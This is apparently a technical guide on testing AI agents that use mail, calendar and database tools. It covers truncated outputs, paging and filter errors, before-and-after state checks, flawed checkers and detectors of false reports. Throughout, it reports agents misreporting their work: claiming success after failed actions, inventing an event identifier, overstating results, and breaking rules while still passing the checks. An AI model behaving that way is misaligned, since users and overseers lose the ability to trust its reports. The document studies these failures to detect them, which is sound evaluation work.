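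### Losses between the wrapper and the model

Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan (2026), in *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window*, measured what a harness removed from tool results before they reached the model. Their agent looked for the causes of faults in recordings of Linux system activity. Over 720 runs, the harness cut 3,827 of 11,189 results (34%) at a fixed length, and every cut left broken JSON. The model had ample room for more text, since the largest prompt filled 5.75% of its context window.

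Cutting a tool's output at a fixed length removes whatever comes last, so some kinds of data can be lost while others are kept. Within the cut results, one list reached the model in 4.7% of 742 calls and another in 99.3%. On a recording from a production system, the tool returned 33,370 characters against a limit of 6,000. The shortened text contained 30 of the 118 records in the first list and none of the 128 in the second. A tester should count each list or field separately, because an average would hide these differences.

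Losing data did not always lead to a wrong answer. In a controlled experiment, the agent identified the faulty process in all 15 runs with truncated results and in 14 of 15 runs with a repaired truncation rule. But the median run with truncated results needed 68 tool calls instead of 53, because the agent had to find the process by another route. The mailbox assistant could also recover the missing messages with narrower searches, as long as it had some sign that messages were missing.

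The wording of a tool's output can make clear to a model that the results are incomplete. Jeffries (2026), in *Who Verifies the Tools?*, studied a research assistant for a historical archive whose search tool returned at most 20 documents. For the year 1920, the tool's output began "Found 20 document(s)", although 4,772 matched. Jeffries gave three models the same results in two versions, one with the original wording and one that stated the true total and warned that the list was incomplete. For searches of this kind, the share of answers with an unsupported claim fell from 62% with the original wording to 0% with the new wording, based on 120 answers for each. The new wording also included instructions on how to treat the result, so stating the total may not explain all of the improvement.

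When a tool's output is cut, advising the agent what to do next may help too. *TurnCost* (2026) examined coding agents whose harness had shortened a tool's output. The agent's next action narrowed the query after 76.9% of the 468 cuts that came with such advice, and after 44.0% of the 50 cuts that came with only a notice of the cut. The second group is small, and the two groups may have differed in other ways.

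Neither change is enough if the tool has no way to return the remaining records. A survey in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) found 36 lookup tools that capped their results, gave no sign that more records existed, and provided no way to reach them. Seven of these returned only the first match. Developers would have to add paging to such tools before an agent could get a complete answer.

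Testers also need to know how their own harness shortens text. Sehgal and colleagues inspected seven agent frameworks. One, langchain-core, had a function that kept only the first 500 characters of a tool's output. Another, smolagents, removed the middle of any result longer than 20,000 characters. A list cut this way would still include the first and last messages of the month, so it would look complete to someone who checked only the two ends.

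### The ToolUniverse audit

Singh and colleagues compared the information available at each layer of real tools in their September 2026 audit of ToolUniverse, a collection of wrappers that connect agents to scientific databases and software. They looked for missing records, fields, filters and functions. They often used a database's own website as the reference and checked whether the same information was available through its API, in the wrapper's output and in the agent's answer.

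The researchers began with 63 resources. A language model agent read the documentation, release notes and reported bugs for each one and suggested places where the website, API and wrapper might disagree. The researchers then ran queries designed to expose each suspected failure. They ran four more queries, usually with different inputs, if the first exposed the failure, and two more if it didn't. A language model judged the results, and two of the researchers repeated the tests by hand for 15 resources.

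The researchers confirmed 91 of the 198 test cases from those 15 resources as failures. They attributed 52 failures to the API layer and 25 to the wrapper. The other 14 came from the resource itself or the agent's interpretation, or had no clear location. The most common problem was missing data or fields (38 occurrences), followed by problems with searching, filtering and ranking (20).

One wrapper returned at most 1,000 rows from EMDB, a database of more than 61,000 molecular structure records. The wrapper for BV-BRC, a database of microbial genomes, received quality scores from the API but left them out of its output, so the agent could not tell good genome records from poor ones, even if the number of records was right.

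The 91 failures are 46% of the cases, but this is not a general failure rate because Singh and colleagues wrote the cases where they already suspected a failure. It is also unclear how they chose the 15 resources, which they describe as selected for their suspected failures in one place and as randomly selected in another.

The split between API gaps and wrapper gaps is also less firm than it appears from the numbers. The paper defines a wrapper gap as a function that the API offers but no wrapper exposes. One of its examples of a wrapper gap is a function for annotating gene sequences in KEGG, a biology database, but the paper says the API lacks this function, so it should count as an API gap. The audit is good evidence that such losses occur before the agent interprets anything, but weaker evidence about how often each layer causes them.

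### Equal counts with different messages

Matching totals don't prove that the tool returned the right records. A July 2025 version of Google's *Searching for Messages* warns that Gmail's API interprets a date as midnight Pacific Standard Time. If the employee works in London, a search for February runs from 8 a.m. on 1 February to 8 a.m. on 1 March.

Suppose the client's ordering system sent five messages in the early hours of 1 February and five in the early hours of 1 March. The search misses the first five and includes the second five. It returns 137 messages, which is the right number, but only 132 of them were sent in February, London time.

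To catch this, the tester compares identifiers and calculates precision, the share of returned records that are correct, and recall, the share of correct records that the tool returned.

```python
expected = set(seeded_ids)
returned = set(tool_ids)
correct = expected & returned

precision = len(correct) / len(returned)
recall = len(correct) / len(expected)

missing = expected - returned
extra = returned - expected
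duplicates = len(tool_ids) - len(returned)
```

The same invented mailbox gives these results for three different faults:

| Fault | Distinct messages returned | Correct | Precision | Recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Paging and text limits | 80 | 80 | 100% | 58% |
| Wrong time zone | 137 | 132 | 96% | 96% |
| Ignored sender filter | 2,000 | 137 | 7% | 100% |

Low recall suggests result limits, missing pages or overly narrow filters. Low precision suggests filters that were too broad or that the service ignored. The list of missing messages is often more useful than either percentage. For example, if all five missing messages arrived before 8 a.m. on the same day, the cause is fairly easy to guess.

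When an API ignores a filter, the count it returns can be hundreds of times too large. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) sent plausible but misspelled or misnamed filters to 15 public research APIs. Ten of the APIs ignored at least one such filter and returned the unfiltered count with a success code. ChEMBL, a database of drug-like molecules, returned a count of 2,921,148 records instead of 4,225. The unfiltered set includes all the correct records, so recall would be 100%, but precision would be about 0.14%.

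The comparison only works if both lists use the same identifier. Each entry in Gmail's reply has a message identifier and a thread identifier, and a count of threads will be lower than a count of messages whenever a thread contains several messages. An export from another system may not include Gmail's identifiers, in which case the tester can use the Message-ID in the email's header.

Google's reference page shows that Gmail can also search by Message-ID, so the tester can look up each missing message. If Gmail finds the message, the date or sender filters in the original search probably excluded it. If Gmail doesn't find it, the message may be in spam, or the script that filled the mailbox may have failed to insert it.

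### When the result is empty

Precision is undefined when a tool returns nothing, and recall is undefined when there is nothing to find. The code above would stop with a division error in either case. Testers therefore need to handle empty results separately, especially because a failed search can look identical to one that correctly finds nothing.

*SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a commercial people-search service. A search for people with the seniority `vp` at companies of a certain size returned 28,417 results. The same search with `vice_president` returned zero results and no error. The service didn't recognise the term, but an agent could easily conclude that no such people existed. When the researchers wrote the company size with a hyphen instead of a comma, the service returned 160,884 results, the same number as with no size filter.

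They then tested twelve models on ordinary requests to such services. In 41% of the 94 runs that ended with an empty result, the agents told the user that nothing existed, and in 12% they invented a figure. The agents tried another value in only 11 runs, and none of those attempts found the missing records. When the tool's schema listed the accepted values, failures on the parameter that had caused the problem fell from 88 of 88 attempts to 0 of 89.

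Li and colleagues also found that the services or the gateway rejected all 111 invalid values that broke a schema rule, while 44 of the 61 that broke a rule stated only in prose failed silently. The researchers are affiliated with the company behind the gateway, and the gateway's automatic checks made 110 of the 111 rejections. The comparison is therefore mainly evidence that checking values against a schema works, whether the service or a gateway does it.

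When a search returns nothing, a tester can first check the raw reply for an error that the wrapper hid, then run the same kind of search for a message that is certainly in the mailbox. If that also returns nothing, the search is broken. If it finds the message, the tester can remove the original filters one at a time to see which one reduces the count to zero. That filter may be correct, or the service may not recognise its value, so the tester still has to check the documentation.

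An agent can use the same steps, but it must not report the unfiltered result as the answer. One model in the SilentProbe study dropped its filter after two empty results and received 42,619,384 rows.

Sometimes the search works but covers less than its output suggests. A tool in Jeffries's archive reported "Searched the FULL text" after reading only the first 1,000,000 characters of a field. In one document, the search term first appeared at character 1,000,072. Jeffries also found that a tool in OpenClaw reported a message as not found if it was outside a window of recent history.

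The same problem can occur within one email thread. Livain (2026), in *Claude Cowork said nobody replied. The reply was message 28*, describes an agent that checked whether outstanding emails had been answered. Its search tool returned a preview with the oldest few messages of each thread. The agent reported that nobody had replied, but the reply was the last of 28 messages. Livain now requires the agent to open the full thread and read the latest message before deciding. This is one user's experience, but a tester can easily reproduce the failure by putting the only reply at the end of a long thread.

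### Limits, dates and default filters

Each service has its own rules, so a wrapper that works for one mail system may miscount in another. Microsoft's *List messages* gives quite different defaults for Outlook from those in Gmail's documentation:

| Setting | Gmail | Outlook |
|---|---|---|
| Messages per page by default | 100 | 10 |
| Maximum per page | 500 | 1,000 |
| How to get the next page | Send back a token | Request the full web address in the reply |
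| Deleted messages | Left out by default | Included |

If the client sent 137 messages and the employee deleted seven, correct wrappers for the two services could return 130 and 137. De Mello, an engineering manager at the email software company Nylas, points out that Gmail's default of leaving out spam and deleted mail breaks full backups and the analysis of phishing messages.

Paging tests should cover accounts with one record fewer than the limit, exactly the limit, and one more than the limit. When a count equals a known limit, records may be missing. Styles and Miller found that even recent models sometimes treated five calendar events as the full list, although the tool's description said it returned at most five.

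Another common mistake is to stop when a page contains fewer records than the wrapper requested. When Dip and colleagues asked for more records per page than the service allowed, 6 of the 14 APIs they could test returned fewer records without an error. A wrapper that requested 1,000 records and received 500 might treat the first page as the last. The wrapper should follow the token or link to the next page until there isn't one.

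Paging can also produce duplicates. If new mail arrives between two requests, some services may move a message from the first page to the second and return it twice. Comparing the number of entries with the number of distinct identifiers reveals the duplicates. A duplicate can hide a missing message, because the extra entry offsets the missing one in the total.

Date filters differ in whether they include the day named. *Considerations for specific field types*, from the banking software company Mambu, says that a "before" filter in its API excludes that day and a separate filter includes it. It also says that a filter with only a date uses local time. The tester can check any service by inserting messages one minute before and one minute after midnight at each end of the period. For Gmail, the wrapper can avoid the time zone problem by giving the start and end as exact times in seconds.

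### Checks without a known total

In a large, changing mailbox, nobody may know the correct count. The tester can still expose errors by changing a search in a way that should have a predictable effect. *Multi-Agent LLM-based Metamorphic Testing for REST APIs* (2026) describes this approach, called metamorphic testing, as running one call, running an altered version and checking how the results relate.

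One such relation is that the parts must add up to the whole. Every message from the client either has an attachment or doesn't. If 52 have one and 85 don't, a search for all of them should return 137. A tool that stops at 100 would return 52, 85 and 100, which don't add up. If a fixed cap on the count is the only fault, this check exposes it whenever the total exceeds the cap and neither part is empty.

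The check can't detect an error that affects every search in the same way. The parts will still add up if the wrapper always searches for the wrong client or always leaves out spam. The check can also fail when nothing is wrong, if a new message arrives between the searches or some records have no value in the field used to divide them.

Dip and colleagues used this relation and a second one that tests for ignored filters. For the second, they replaced a filter's value and checked whether the count changed. If a search for the client's address and a search for an unrelated address both return 2,000 messages, the tool is probably ignoring the address. This check caught 26 of the 28 ignored filter names in their test of public APIs.

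Adding one matching record should raise the count by exactly one. In a test account, the tester can insert a message from the client, wait until Gmail can find it, and repeat the search. A tool that stops at 100 will return 100 both times. The tester should also insert a message that doesn't match, which should leave the count unchanged. Each message tests only how the tool handles similar messages, so it's worth repeating the test with messages that have an alias, an attachment or a date near the end of the month.

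Two independent searches can also help estimate how many messages both missed. Suppose a search for the client's address finds 90 messages and a search for the client's order numbers finds 80. Sixty messages appear in both results, so the searches found 90 + 80 − 60 = 110 different messages.

The order-number search found 60 of the 90 messages from the address search, or two thirds. If it also found two thirds of all the client's messages, its 80 messages are two thirds of the total:

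estimated total = 90 × 80 ÷ 60 = 120

About 10 messages therefore appeared in neither search. Ecologists use the same calculation, called capture–recapture, to estimate animal populations. Chance alone makes the estimated total uncertain, and a standard approximation gives a 95% range of about 111 to 128 messages.

The calculation assumes that the searches are independent, so a message found by one is no more or less likely to turn up in the other. It also assumes that all the messages found are from the client and that the mailbox didn't change between searches. Two searches through Gmail's API can easily fail to be independent. If another 30 messages are in spam, neither search can find them, and the estimate stays at 120 although the true total is 150. When both searches miss the same messages for the same reason, the estimate is too low. If the searches tend to find different kinds of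 message, they overlap less and the estimate is too high.

These checks can run in the finished agent as well as in tests, but the harness has to act on the result. Dip and colleagues gave seven models tools with silent faults that the sum check could detect. Without the check, 74.0% of the answers were wrong. Warning the agent reduced that to 70.1%, while having the harness withhold the suspect count reduced it to 1.7%. When the count was withheld, the agents mostly said they couldn't determine it, and the share of correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. The check can keep an employee from getting a false count of the client's messages, but someone still has to repair the tool to get the right one.

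## Checking what the agent changed

When an agent moves a meeting, the evidence is in the calendar itself, rather than in a list of returned records that the tester can count. The state check for a tool that writes therefore needs records of the system from before and after the run, so that the tester can list every difference and decide which ones should be there.

### Comparing the calendar before and after

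Suppose the employee asks the assistant to move a client review on 14 April 2026 from 10:00 to 15:00, London time. The assistant makes this call:

```json
{
  "name": "move_event",
  "arguments": {
    "event_id": "ev_17",
    "start": "2026-04-14T15:00",
    "end": "2026-04-14T16:00",
    "time_zone": "Europe/London"
  }
}
```

The tool returns "ok". A test that checks only the call passes, because the agent chose the right tool, event and times.

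For the state check, the tester wrote down before the run which changes the task requires, allows and forbids:

| Change to the calendar | Rule | What the tester finds |
|---|---|---|
| `ev_17` runs from 15:00 to 16:00 | Required | It still starts at 10:00 |
| `ev_17` has a new "last updated" time | Allowed | No change |
| Anything else changes | Forbidden | A new event at 15:00 has the same title and no guests |

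The state check finds two errors. The wrapper copied the meeting to the new time without its guests, and it left the original in place, so the client will still turn up at 10:00. The agent's call was correct, so it is the wrapper that needs to be fixed.

If the tester stores the calendar as a dictionary of events, the comparison takes a few lines of Python:

```python
before = read_calendar()
run_agent()
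after = read_calendar()

added = after.keys() - before.keys()
deleted = before.keys() - after.keys()
changed = {
    (event, field)
    for event in before.keys() & after.keys()
    for field in before[event].keys() | after[event].keys()
    if before[event].get(field) != after[event].get(field)
}

permitted = {("ev_17", "start"), ("ev_17", "end"), ("ev_17", "updated")}
passed = (
    not added
    and not deleted
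    and changed <= permitted
    and after["ev_17"]["start"] == "2026-04-14T15:00+01:00"
    and after["ev_17"]["end"] == "2026-04-14T16:00+01:00"
)
```

The function `read_calendar` should bypass the wrapper under test and read every calendar the agent can reach. If the agent can also send mail, the tester needs a record of the outbox too.

Two snapshots can't show what happened between them. If the assistant deletes the review and then restores it exactly, the snapshots match, although the guests may have received a cancellation. Only the log of calls or the outbox would reveal that.

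### A success code for a meeting at the wrong time

*An Agentic Tale* (Lhotka, 2026) describes a real calendar tool that failed this way. The post is a comic anecdote told in the voice of the agent, RockBot, but it gives enough detail to understand the fault.

The user wanted an event on 11 March at 4 p.m. Central Time. RockBot first said it had replaced the old event, but it had not called the tool and had invented the event identifier it gave. After the user objected, it called the tool with the time 16:00 and the time zone `America/Chicago`. The tool returned the success code 200, and RockBot reported that the event was in place.

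The tool had ignored the time zone and treated 16:00 as UTC, so it created the event at 11 a.m. Chicago time. RockBot tried again with the same result. By the user's count, the calendar then had four wrong entries at 11 a.m. and nothing at 4 p.m. RockBot found the cause only when it read back the details of an event it had created, which gave the start as 16:00 UTC and 11:00 local time.

A check of the tool calls would have passed each of these attempts. A state check would have failed the first, because the required event was missing and there was an extra event at 11 a.m. RockBot could also have caught the fault itself with a read-back, a new query made after an action to see whether it took effect.

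### Deciding which final states are correct

The simplest rule is to compare the final records with one expected state. τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated customer, uses the database to determine whether the agent passes. Advani chose it because the result does not depend on the agent's wording.

A test that accepts only one final state is too strict when a request has several good answers. If the employee asks for "an hour with the client on Thursday afternoon", the assistant could reasonably pick 13:00 or 15:00. The tests in AppWorld, a benchmark built on simulated apps, accept different solutions and check the final state for unintended changes. For the Thursday meeting, such a test might require exactly one new event, an hour long, on Thursday afternoon, with the client as a guest and no clash with another meeting.

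In *Agent-Diff*, Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026) apply the same idea to business software. They built replicas of Slack, Google Calendar, the file store Box and the project tracker Linear. The agent writes code that calls the replicas' APIs. The benchmark copies every table in the database before and after each run, then sorts the differences into added, deleted and updated records.

The tester describes each required change in a short rule that specifies the kind of change, the table, the values to look for and how many records should match. In one Box task, one rule requires the agent to delete a misfiled copy of a file, and another requires it to tag the correctly filed copy. A separate list contains fields to ignore, such as the time of the last update.

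Any change that neither the rules nor the ignore list covers gives the whole task a score of zero. An agent that meets eight of ten requirements but also deletes an unrelated record gets 0 out of 10, not 8. This is harsh, but meeting the other requirements doesn't make up for the lost record.

Nine models attempted the 224 tasks three times each without API documentation. On a 100-point score that gives credit for partly finished tasks, DeepSeek-v3.2 did best with 88.1 and Llama 4 Scout did worst with 38.0. DeepSeek-v3.2 completed 76% of tasks in full with no unexplained changes, and Llama 4 Scout completed 29%. These percentages are the better guide for someone deciding whether to give an agent access to a calendar. Current models are well ahead of all nine.

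The documentation raised the average pass rate by 7.0 percentage points, though the gain in the partial-credit score was too small to distinguish from chance. In one run without documentation, Claude Haiku 4.5 tried to organise files through the wrong part of Box's API and received null replies, but still reported success. With documentation, it used the right functions and completed the task.

### How often the calls succeed and the records are wrong

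Microsoft's ThinkingBox benchmark repeats state checks on a larger scale. Kundu (2026) introduced it on Hugging Face in October in *The Agent Said It Was Done. The Database Disagreed*, and *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) gives the full method. ThinkingBox has 507 workflows in five fictional companies, including an online shop, a hotel group and an insurer. In each run, an agent talks to a simulated user and changes records through tools. The benchmark then compares the final database with the expected one, field by field, and fails the run for any wrong, missing or extra change.

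Each model attempted every workflow 20 times. Claude Opus 5 passed 66.5% of its runs, the highest rate, but passed all 20 runs on only 47.5% of the workflows. Qwen3.8-27B passed at least once on 89.4% of the workflows and all 20 times on 10.9%. A tester who ran each workflow once would see many passes that the same agent could not repeat reliably.

To see how often the calls looked right while the records were wrong, Li and colleagues sorted the failed runs by their main visible symptom. In an average of 10.3% of failed runs across 14 models, a tool had successfully changed something but the records did not meet the requirements. For example, the agent might have updated the wrong customer's record. Multiplying this share by each model's failure rate gives the share of all runs:

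| Model | Runs that failed | Failed runs with a wrong update | Share of all runs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5 | 33.5% | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.6% | 8.3% | 2.9% |
| Grok-4.3 | 85.6% | 22.5% | 19.3% |
| o3-pro | 80.7% | 27.8% | 22.4% |

Across all 14 models, an average of about 7% of runs were labeled as containing a wrong update. The true share may be higher, because each failed run received only one label. The most common label, at 79.9%, was for failing to recover from a tool error or an unsuccessful lookup, and some of those runs may also have contained a wrong update.

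*CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) shows how a wrong update can get past several other checks. In a simulated shop, an agent put a $15.50 purchase through the checkout twice. Its reply was acceptable, and its tool calls included the expected ones in the right order. Only the state check failed, because the customer's loyalty balance was 310 points instead of 155. Across 16 systems and the 402 tasks that set requirements for the reply, about one run in ten (650 runs) had an acceptable reply but failed another check.

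*EmailBench* (Singh, Uniyal and colleagues, 2026) reports an even wider gap between how often calls run and how often tasks pass in email and calendar work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest pass rate of eight model configurations on the 206 tasks. It passed only 33.5% of them, although 99.7% of its 1,170 tool calls ran without a visible failure. It passed eight of the nine tasks about folders and two of the twelve about changing a calendar. Those rates are rough because there were so few calendar tasks and each was run only once.

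An agent can fail a task in EmailBench by answering a question badly, even if it leaves no wrong records, because nearly half of the 258 coded checks (123) test for particular text in the answer. The results show that successful calls are poor evidence of a finished task, but they don't show how often a calendar ended up wrong.

### Correct records reached the wrong way

Suppose the employee has told the assistant to ask the client before moving any shared meeting. If the assistant moves the client review without asking, the calendar still ends up as the tester expected, so the state check passes. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) calls this a "corrupt success".

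GPT-5 judged runs by three models on airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. It checked for six kinds of violation: breaking a rule, misstating a rule, misreporting data, claiming an action the agent had not taken, ignoring the user's wishes, and leaving a question unanswered. It found at least one violation in 27% of its own passing runs and in up to 78% of Mistral Large 3's.

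Counting only clean runs lowered GPT-5's success rate on retail tasks from 79% to 58%, and Mistral's from 68% to 16%. It also put Kimi K2 Thinking ahead of Mistral, 27% to 16%, where Mistral had led 68% to 61%.

The researchers read all 131 airline runs that the judge had labelled corrupt and agreed with 94% to 95% of the labels, depending on the model. This is good evidence that the labels were accurate, but it doesn't show how many violations the judge missed. GPT-5 also judged its own runs, which might have biased the results in its favour.

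The range of 27% to 78% does not mean that the database checks were wrong that often, because an unanswered question counts the same as a forbidden refund, and many of the violations concerned what the agent said. In Kimi's airline runs, for example, misstated rules and misreported data made up about 65% of the violations. The records in these runs could be correct even though the agent had misled the customer.

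Where the procedure matters, the tester has to check the calls and messages as well as the final state. For the shared meeting, the log should show that the agent messaged the client and received an answer before calling `move_event`. Banerjee and colleagues also fail a run if the agent attempts a forbidden action, even if the tool rejects it and the records stay the same.

Checking prohibitions alone is not enough, since an agent that does nothing breaks none. The agents respected all the prohibitions in 91.2% of 2,640 runs on tasks that included them, but met all the requirements in only 66.8%.

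### When the checker is wrong

The person who writes a checker may misunderstand the task, so the checker can pass a bad run or fail a good one.

Some of EmailBench's checks can let bad runs pass. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that confirming that a folder exists does not show that the agent moved the right messages into it. A task also passes with half of the available points, as long as no check marked as critical fails.

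More worryingly, 54 tasks called for tools the agents did not have or named a user other than the owner of the test mailbox. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 48.1% of these, compared with 28.3% of the other 152. Some may have been possible without the missing tools or data. But a language model was the only grader for 42.6% of the 54 tasks, compared with 13.2% of the rest, so lenient grading is a plausible explanation for the higher pass rate.

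EmailBench can also mislead an agent that checks its own work. It records the agent's changes in a separate log, but later searches still read the original messages. An agent that files a message and then looks for it may find it in its old folder, conclude that the action failed and repeat it.

Cao and colleagues found good runs that τ-bench had marked as failures. Some task definitions left out legitimate ways to help the customer. When an agent used one of these, the result met a written requirement but failed the database comparison because a record had changed. They also found accidental passes. The simulated customer sometimes confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent never had the chance to carry out the action.

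*Iteratively improving public benchmarks* (Makeshift, November 2026) reports that a Microsoft audit flagged 22 flawed tasks in DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench 4.0. A flawed task may produce the wrong verdict on every run or only on an unusual one, so this count is not an error rate.

A checker has two error rates, which are the share of bad runs it passes and the share of good runs it fails. An overall score can hide both. Take 1,000 runs, of which 600 are really good, and a checker that fails 5% of good runs and passes 10% of bad ones:

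| | Checker passes | Checker fails | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Good runs | 570 | 30 | 600 |
| Bad runs | 40 | 360 | 400 |
| Total | 610 | 390 | 1,000 |

The measured success rate is 61%, close to the true 60%, even though 70 verdicts are wrong. Anyone who used the passed runs as examples of good work would include 40 bad ones.

Such errors matter more when developers use the verdicts to train a model, as in *ThinkingBox* (Jaloza, 2026). Training on its verdicts raised Qwen3.8-27B's pass rate from 51.7% to 60.8%. The same process would reward a model for any bad run that the checker passes.

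### Testing the checker

The tester can find many faults in a checker without running an agent, by changing the records by hand and seeing what verdict comes back. For the client review, six runs are enough to start with:

| What the tester does | Correct verdict | Likely fault if the verdict is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Moves `ev_17` to 15:00 | Pass | The expected state is wrong, or a harmless field is missing from the permitted list |
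| Changes the end time first, then the start time | Pass | The checker demands one particular sequence of calls |
| Does nothing | Fail | The starting records already meet the requirements |
| Moves a different meeting to 15:00 | Fail | The checker accepts any meeting at that time |
| Moves `ev_17` to 15:00 UTC | Fail | The checker ignores the time zone |
| Moves `ev_17` correctly and deletes another event | Fail | The checker looks only at `ev_17` |

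The wrong runs work like mutation testing, except that the tester introduces a fault into the records instead of the code. Like agent runs, each wrong run should start from freshly restored records.

Benchmark builders already do parts of this. Banerjee and colleagues ran a known solution to every task and confirmed that it reached the required state. Li and colleagues required each ThinkingBox check to reject runs that do nothing, make wrong changes, miss required changes or make extra ones.

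Testers can also use the run with an extra deletion to find out quickly where a borrowed benchmark checks for unwanted changes. Pysklo and colleagues write that τ-bench checks only the target records, while Cao and colleagues found that its database comparison penalised any change. Cao and colleagues' description is probably more reliable because they looked at actual verdicts, but a tester can check a given version in a few minutes. CRM-Agent-Bench checks for unwanted changes only in the records that each task lists, so it could miss one elsewhere.

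For some requests, the correct result is no change. If the employee asks the assistant to move a meeting that it doesn't have permission to move, the calendar will look the same whether the agent refuses or crashes. The tester then needs to check something else too, such as whether the reply explains the refusal. ThinkingBox checks the final reply in 30 of its 507 workflows, where the database can't show whether the agent met a requirement. In the other 477, an agent can pass even if it tells the user something false about what it did.

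According to Hugging Face's *OpenEnv documentation*, ThinkingBox never counts crashes of the test software as failed tasks, and it keeps its checking code inside the test environment, where the agent can't read it.

After real agents have run, someone should read random samples of the passes and the failures, including the records. Li and colleagues read transcripts for this purpose but changed a task only if they found a defect in the task or its check, since a model can fail a sound task. Even if fifty sampled passes contain no mistakes, the true error rate among all passes could still be as high as about 7%. If one of the fifty is wrong, the tester can add it to the table of hand-made runs, correct the checker and rescore all the saved runs.

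## Detecting confidently wrong outputs

To run a state check, a tester has to write down the correct result beforehand, and nobody will do that for every request once employees use the mailbox assistant daily. The tester needs another way to find runs where the agent's report is probably wrong, preferably before anyone acts on it.

### How often agents falsely report success

Advani counted false successes in 9,876 runs by eight model families on τ²-bench, which compares the final database with the expected one. The agent failed in 1,730 of the runs. Advani searched the agent's last message in each failed run for phrases that claim completion, such as "successfully" or "has been", and for phrases that admit failure, such as "I cannot". A run counted as a false success if the message only claimed completion, as an honest failure if it only admitted failure, and as ambiguous if it did both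 or neither. This gave 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 ambiguous cases. A person read 200 of the runs labelled false success or honest failure and agreed with 91.5% of the labels.

False successes made up 45% to 48% of the failures in the airline and retail domains. About one in ten of all runs in those two domains ended with an agent claiming something that had not happened. The share of failures that were false successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The Qwen model is a reasoning model, but in these runs it mostly reasoned about why the action should have worked and did not check whether it had.

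In the telecom domain, false successes were only 3% of failures. The simulated customer in that domain can also operate and inspect the phone, so they would probably object to a false "it's fixed". This is weak evidence for giving users a way to check an agent's work, because telecom is the only domain in the data where the customer can do this, it had just 15 false successes, and its tasks involve troubleshooting a device rather than issuing refunds. The list of phrases may also fit refunds better, since "your data is working again" contains none of them. Still, even if every ambiguous telecom failure were a false success, the share would be 21%, less than half of the share in the other domains.

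Advani's second set of runs comes from AppWorld, where some agents finish by writing "success" or "fail" to a database, so identifying a claim of success does not require interpreting the agent's wording. Agents wrote "success" in 1,425 (75.8%) of the 1,879 failed runs that had one of these statuses. These runs used older models, such as GPT-4o, and cover only two of the four agent designs, because the other two never wrote "fail". Newer agents can falsely claim success about as often in other settings. In *RUIBench* (2026), a benchmark for controlling robots, Claude Code claimed completion in 82.1% of its failed attempts and Codex in 70.9%.

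### Reading the result back

A read-back is the only detector here that checks the records themselves. It requires an extra query per action, and someone has to write down what should be true after each kind of action.

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes a wrapper that waits after a timeout or another unclear reply, then queries the records. The wrapper returns one of three verdicts: the action took effect, it didn't, or the records can't yet show which. It repeats the action only if the records show that it didn't take effect.

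Simulator tests of the wrapper used 25 runs per setting. In one task, the agent had to activate a customer's account and send one welcome message. In the setting with the most faults, the success rate rose from 64% without the wrapper to 100% with it, and the share of runs with a duplicated action fell from 72% to 20%. This comparison somewhat overstates the wrapper's benefit, because the agent without it was instructed to retry without checking. In a separate experiment, checking without retrying did at least as well as checking and then retrying (80% against 72%), while retrying without checking reached 58%.

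This routine can miss silent failures because it accepts a clear success reply without checking. It would have missed the one in RockBot's calendar tool. To catch these failures, the wrapper has to read back after successful replies as well.

Reading a record back to confirm a write can also mislead. Some services take a few seconds to show a change, so a query made too early returns the old record. A check that an invoice row exists passes even if the amount is missing, so it has to cover every field that matters. If the wrapper drops the time zone both when it writes and when it reads, a meeting meant for 16:00 reads back as 16:00 even if the service stored it in the wrong time zone.

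The most common mistake may be to check whether the action succeeded rather than whether the request was fulfilled. Suppose the assistant was asked to label all 240 of a client's messages and labelled only 100. A read-back that checks only those 100 messages will pass. It should instead search for any message from the client that still lacks the label, and fetch every page of results.

The robot experiments support this. Telling the agents which individual actions had failed reduced the share of failed attempts that they claimed to have completed only from 87.5% to 81.2%, because a task can fail even when every action succeeds. But the agents often had enough evidence to recognise the failure. A fresh model that saw only the last camera images, which the agent had also received, recognised 70% of Claude Code's false claims and 81% of Codex's. These figures don't count true claims that the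 model wrongly rejected, so a model that rejected every claim would score 100%.

### Comparing the report with the log

When nobody can query the system, the log of tool calls and results is the next best record. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) used such logs in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* to check what coding agents tell developers about their work. They sampled reports from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents, and compared each claim with the log up to that point. Of 435 reports, 162 (37%) had at least one claim that the log contradicted or did not support.

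The researchers examined 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong. In 69% of them, the agent had overstated what its work achieved. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done", but the developer was waiting on a different repository. Another reported that the number of pending to-do files had risen from 6 to 14, when the directory listing showed 10. Dealing with a false claim took an average of 4.3 further user messages and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time (median 5.6 minutes). The sample includes only errors that users noticed, so it may miss subtler ones.

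Yang and colleagues then built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to pick out each checkable claim, compare it with the log and return a verdict with the evidence. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When they just asked the same model to find any unfaithful claims, it caught 60%, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The test covered 2,356 claims. The published rates imply that about 480 were unfaithful, so FaithDetector would have caught about 420 of them and wrongly flagged about 40 other claims. It wrongly flagged one claim because nobody had confirmed that a file existed, although the installer normally creates that file.

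Those rates measure how well FaithDetector agrees with people who read the same log. The test excluded claims that could not be confirmed or refuted from the log, and neither the people nor the detector could tell whether the log itself was right. The assistant's count of 100 messages would therefore pass, because it matches what the wrapper returned.

Having a large model read the whole log for every report is expensive, but ordinary code can do part of the job. It can check that every number in the answer appears in a tool result or follows from one, and that every action the agent claims to have taken has a matching tool call. The second check would have caught RockBot's claim that it had replaced a calendar event, because it hadn't called the tool.

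### A second model as judge

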